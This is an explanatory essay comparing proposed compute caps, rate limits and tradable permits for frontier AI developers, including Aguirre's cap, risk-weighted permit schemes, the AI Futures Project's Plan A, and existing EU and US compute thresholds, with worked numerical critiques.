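The radiation rule is milder because it doesn't assume the worst case, and this compromise lets people keep working. A similar one might suit unfamiliar actions whose possible losses are small, such as purchases on a card with a $500 limit. The same approach would be dangerous for a new tool that could do unlimited damage. Even the highest existing charge might be too low for such a tool, so the software should refuse the action or ask a person.

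A company should keep its assumed charges separate from its records of actual losses, just as employers keep assumed doses out of workers' permanent records. Otherwise an unfamiliar but harmless tool would seem to have a history of large losses, and the company would keep overcharging for its use.

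## Caps and rate limits proposed for AI developers

Nobody has good data on how much harm AI systems cause, so most proposals for limiting AI developers measure computation, or *compute*, instead. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, points out that cloud companies already log and bill compute by the GPU-hour, the work of one AI chip for one hour. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that a regulator can estimate the compute needed to train a model beforehand and check the figure afterwards. Training a leading model costs millions of dollars, so a rule that applies only to very large amounts of compute would not affect universities and small companies.

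The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Training a model takes a total number of operations, while the speed of a group of chips is measured in operations per second. A data centre that performs 10^20 operations a second (a 1 followed by 20 zeros) needs about 116 days to perform 10^27. With twice as many chips, it performs the same total in 58 days. A limit on operations per second alone would therefore only delay a large training run. If the only limit were on the total used in training, the owner could still run the finished model at any speed.

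### A cap on the total and a limit on speed

Chapter 8 of Anthony Aguirre's online essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes both a cap and a rate limit on AI computation. Aguirre, a physicist, wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because he thinks nobody could control it. No more than 10^27 operations could go into any output of an AI model, and no system could run faster than 10^20 operations a second. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 operations in total or 10^18 a second.

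*Keep The Future Human* gives two main reasons for counting computation. First, an inspector can check how much computation was used, whereas a legal definition of a dangerous capability would be hard to apply. Second, so few companies make advanced AI chips that governments would need only a handful to cooperate. The chips could also help enforce the limit by stopping after a licensed number of operations until a regulator allowed more.

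The essay's *Appendixes* explain which operations count toward a model's total. If a developer spends 8 × 10^26 operations training a large model, then uses that model's output to train a small one with another 10^26, the small model's total is 9 × 10^26. Without this rule, a developer could pass a large model's abilities to a small one that appeared to need little computation. But operations spent on discarded models don't count, so a developer could train ten models with 10^26 operations each, keep the best, and report only 10^26.

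Computation used to run a model also counts, until a person significantly changes the model's input. Under these definitions, an agent built on the small model would have 10^26 operations left. At the highest permitted speed, it would use them up in under 12 days and then have to stop until a person intervened.

Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOPs applies to each model separately, like a radiation worker's dose limit, so it doesn't restrict how many models a company trains or how much computation the world uses. When he proposed it, the cap was above the total for any known model. Leading models have since reached roughly that level, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (December 2026), so the cap would now restrict developers almost immediately.

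### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph would cap the total across developers. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, limit the computation available for them in a given period, and issue permits that developers could trade. Independent evaluations would help to set a risk multiplier for each developer:

permits needed = computation × risk multiplier

A developer with strong safeguards might have a multiplier of 0.5 and need 10 permits for 20 units of computation, while a careless one with a multiplier of 2 would need 40, so safety work would save money. Christoph would enforce the system with random audits and rising penalties, and spend auction revenue on purposes such as audit capacity in countries that lack it.

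With 100 permits, developers could use 100 units of computation if every multiplier were 1, but 200 if every multiplier were 0.5. The scheme caps total computation weighted by these multipliers, which is an improvement if the multipliers track risk. If evaluators gave everyone 0.5 under pressure from the industry, they would double the computation allowed without changing the official cap. Christoph acknowledges that bank regulators face the same problem when they set capital requirements according to the riskiness of a bank's loans, but he argues that imperfect pricing still works better than none.

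### A cap that grows with use

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose allowances for the computation that companies use to run models for customers. They leave out training because they fear that a cap on it would damage research. Their main aims are to save energy and help smaller companies compete. Each company would receive free allowances according to this formula:

allowances = O × B × C

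O is the number of operations the company uses, B is a benchmark for the power needed per operation, and C is an adjustment that is normally 1.

This "cap-and-trade" system is an intensity limit, like China's carbon market, because allowances grow with use and the formula doesn't limit the total across companies. With a benchmark of one allowance per unit of computation, a company that uses 100 units but needs only 80 allowances can sell 20. If it doubles its computation at the same efficiency, it can sell 40. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall over time and reduce the total number of operations, but a lower benchmark directly reduces only the power allowed for each operation.

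They also prove a theorem about how much computation a company would choose. In their model, more computation (x) reduces a model's errors, at a rate that depends on k. Each unit costs a, and the company can buy or sell permission to use a unit at price b. The most profitable amounts are:

without the scheme: x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

with the scheme: x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

Because b is above zero, the company uses less. With k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, its use falls from 10 units to 5.

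The algebra is right, but the company's allowance doesn't appear in the second formula, so the whole reduction comes from the price. A tax of 0.03 would have the same effect. The proof also treats that price as fixed. If ten identical companies each used 10 units and received permission for 10, the theorem implies that each would cut to 5 and sell the rest, but there would be no buyers. The price would fall to zero and no company would cut its use. To keep the price at 0.03, the regulator would have to allow each company only 5 units.

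The theorem also assumes a fixed allowance, but under the allocation formula the allowance grows with use. The table shows what the same company would choose if its allowance grew immediately.

| Allowance | Computation used |
|---|---|
| No scheme | 10 |
| Fixed amount | 5 |
| Equal to the company's own use | 10 |
| 1.2 times the company's own use | 15.8 |

In the last row, an efficient company uses more computation than it would with no scheme, because each extra unit earns it spare allowances to sell. The fuel standard gave ethanol the same kind of subsidy. Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU's practice of averaging output over two years, which would delay and weaken this effect.

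### Slowing the growth of hardware

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The group's *AI 2040* describes this "Plan A" as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under the plan, the United States, China and other countries would limit the production of robots and AI chips and auction tradable permits to build them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that selling permits before anyone builds the hardware makes the charge harder to evade than a later tax.

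Plan A limits how fast countries add hardware, but the stock keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that the plan pauses improvements in AI software from about 2030 while total computing capacity rises about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the agreement then collapsed, developers could use all that hardware at once. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times the computing capacity makes AI development about five times faster at this stage. At that rate, a hundred times the capacity would make it about 25 times faster, and a year's progress would take about two weeks. With the capacity reached by 2040, it would take less than a day.

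The AI Futures Project recognises this danger and proposes that the United States and China be able to destroy each other's AI hardware if the agreement fails. That might deter cheating, but it would be a drastic way to deal with a stock that the agreement had allowed to build up.

### Limits on how companies use their computation

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) sets out measures that the US government could take alone. One would require AI companies to use at least 70% of their computation to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety research, with limited exceptions. Regulators can't easily tell safety research from other AI research, but a company has little reason to pass off other research as safety research if its competitors can read the results.

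Like other rate limits, a percentage limit lets the total grow. Under a 5% limit, a company that expanded from 100 units of computation to 2,000 could increase the computation it uses for capabilities from 5 units to 100. An absolute limit, which the AI Futures Project lists among other possible designs, would prevent this.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) work out how to check such limits. Companies would record the GPU-hours and purpose of each computing job. In their example, work on capabilities falls from 66% of a company's computation to 20%. They estimate that strong auditing could keep errors to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

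Another measure would bar companies from using an AI model in their own research until nine months after it finished training. This would slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next, without limiting how much computation anyone uses.

The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term measure limits risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe, such as AI permanently taking power from humanity, and the government would set a ceiling, for instance 1% a month. This is a rate limit on a harm that nobody could undo. If three companies each stayed exactly at the ceiling for 18 months, the chance of catastrophe would be:

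1 − 0.99^54 = 42%

After five years it would be 84%. The AI Futures Project calls the ceiling "enormously high" and contrasts it with the US aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. It suggests 1% because, in its example, development at full speed carries a 75% risk, and regulation by the United States alone could cut that to about 40%. Even on those assumptions, the government would need to limit the total risk as well as the monthly risk, because a longer period of development could cancel the benefit.

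### Dividing a budget for risk

*Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, part of an online framework for managing AI risk, also proposes budgeting risk itself. It suggests a limit, in dollars a month, on "delegation risk", the risk an organisation takes on by handing work to AI systems. Policymakers would choose an acceptable total and divide it among sectors such as healthcare and finance. Each sector would divide its share among organisations, which would divide theirs among individual AI systems. Organisations could trade any part of their share they didn't need.

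The framework compares several ways to divide the total. Shares based on current use of AI reward companies that adopted it early. Giving every AI system an equal share doesn't account for what each system does, and a company could get ten shares by splitting one system into ten. A third method gives smaller budgets to organisations with advanced safety teams, since they can do more checking. But that would give the largest budgets to developers with the least experience of preventing harm, and it would penalise a company for improving its safety team.

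The framework also suggests that an organisation cut its own limit by 10% a year. Like the shrinking allowances described earlier, this turns a renewing limit into a cumulative cap, as long as nobody later loosens it. If the limit started at $1 million a month, the total would never exceed $120 million.

Delegation risk is much harder to measure than carbon dioxide, which an inspector can measure with a sensor. Estimates of delegation risk depend on tests, expert judgement and guesses about rare events. It is also unclear whether a failure should count against the company that built the model, the company that deployed it or the user. Until organisations agree on this, two of them could each assume that the other is responsible for the same risk.

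### The rules that governments adopted

Governments have mostly used computation to decide which developers need closer attention.

| Rule | Level | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations in total | The developer must assess risks, test the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 operations in total, or a cluster of chips capable of 10^20 a second | The company must report to the government |
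| US chip export rule of 2025 | About 50,000 advanced chips per country over three years | The government would normally refuse further exports |

The EU's threshold applies to a total that includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, but it isn't a cap, because developers may exceed it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce developers' duties by restricting access to models and imposing fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

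President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used both a total and a rate of computation because the government wanted to know about large models and about data centres able to train them. It set a lower total, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

An export rule issued in the last days of the Biden administration came closest to a cumulative cap. It limited the computing capacity that most countries could import between 2025 and 2027. But orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips a year for each buyer didn't count toward the limit, so thirty buyers in one country could import 51,000 chips in a year, more than the country's allocation for all three years. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

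A threshold for closer scrutiny and a cap also tend to need opposite adjustments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that the 10^26 threshold will rise over time so that it covers only a few leading systems. The EU has not yet raised its own threshold, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass it. David Sacks, a former adviser to Trump, said in November that a proposed American threshold of 10^25 could burden smaller developers. A cap meant to limit capability might instead have to fall as algorithms improve.

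### Computation is a poor measure of harm

Two models trained with the same amount of computation can pose very different risks, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a program for designing medicines. The program normally steers away from toxic molecules. When researchers reversed that preference, it needed less than six hours to propose tens of thousands of possible poisons, some of them already known as chemical weapons. Specialised scientific models like this can need very little computation.

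Most proponents accept that compute is only an indirect measure of harm. Christoph writes that "compute is not harm" and wants permits to work alongside evaluations and incident reporting. Aguirre calls computation a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Lower thresholds for biological models, like the one in Biden's order, address part of the problem. Using compute as a proxy is easier to defend for a reporting threshold than for a cap, because an unnecessary report creates some paperwork for a developer, while a cap could stop a safe and useful project.

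The relationship between computation and capability also changes. The law journal article cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling computation every nine months. At that rate, 10^27 operations three years from now would achieve as much as 16 times that many would today. To keep capability from rising, regulators would by then have to cut Aguirre's limit to about 6 × 10^25. Improvements made after the main training run can further add as much capability as increasing training computation five-fold or even twenty-fold.

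Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap to compensate. But chips are getting faster too, so the rules would cover ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually perhaps single ones. He admits that computation may one day become largely irrelevant, in which case governments would need rules based on capability or risk, which the cap would have given them time to develop.

The AI Futures Project also says that its percentage limits would delay development mostly while AI is relatively weak. Extra time would be most valuable later, when the systems are more dangerous and could also help with safety research. Its risk ceiling would address this, but the ceiling relies on assessors' judgement, which makes it easier to abuse than a percentage that applies to everyone. Companies could lobby the assessors, and a hostile government could use their ratings to punish a company it disliked.

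### Moving and dividing the work

Developers might split a training run into pieces that each stay below a threshold. Aguirre's accounting rules would add together pieces that contributed to the same model, but only if someone kept honest records of all of them. Developers could also use ordinary consumer chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that Plan A covers this case. If production of consumer chips seemed likely to roughly double, governments could require permits for those chips too, or have manufacturers redesign them so that they couldn't train AI.

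It is harder to prevent companies from moving to another country. Bornstein and Bedi give allowances away partly because they expect companies to leave if they have to pay. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that the industry must slow down (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Trump rejected a slowdown within days, saying that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*) adds that the executive behind the proposal conceded that the two countries might not be able to achieve a verifiable limit.

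The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could still slow AI development on its own for a while. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models. A longer delay would need a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a full draft treaty, meant to last potentially for decades, and a plan to introduce it in stages.

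### Generous first caps

The EU's carbon market began with too many allowances. AI limits could easily start out too generous as well, because companies know more than regulators about how much computation they need and have good reason to ask for plenty. In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that companies commit a quarter of their computation to safety once models reach a capability score well above today's best. ptd admits that this is far too little, but argues that companies might agree to it and that it would set a precedent.

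Christoph replies that regulators can tighten a loose cap. The EU did so, and emissions covered by its market have fallen by about 47%. The AI Futures Project likewise suggests starting with 5% of computation for safety research and raising the share once auditors have learned to check it.

Tightening an AI cap would not undo what developers had already done under the looser one. The EU could cancel surplus allowances before anyone used them, but a regulator that lowered a training cap from 10^27 operations to 10^26 would still have to deal with every model developers had trained under the higher cap. Nobody can recall all the copies of a model that a developer has released for anyone to download.
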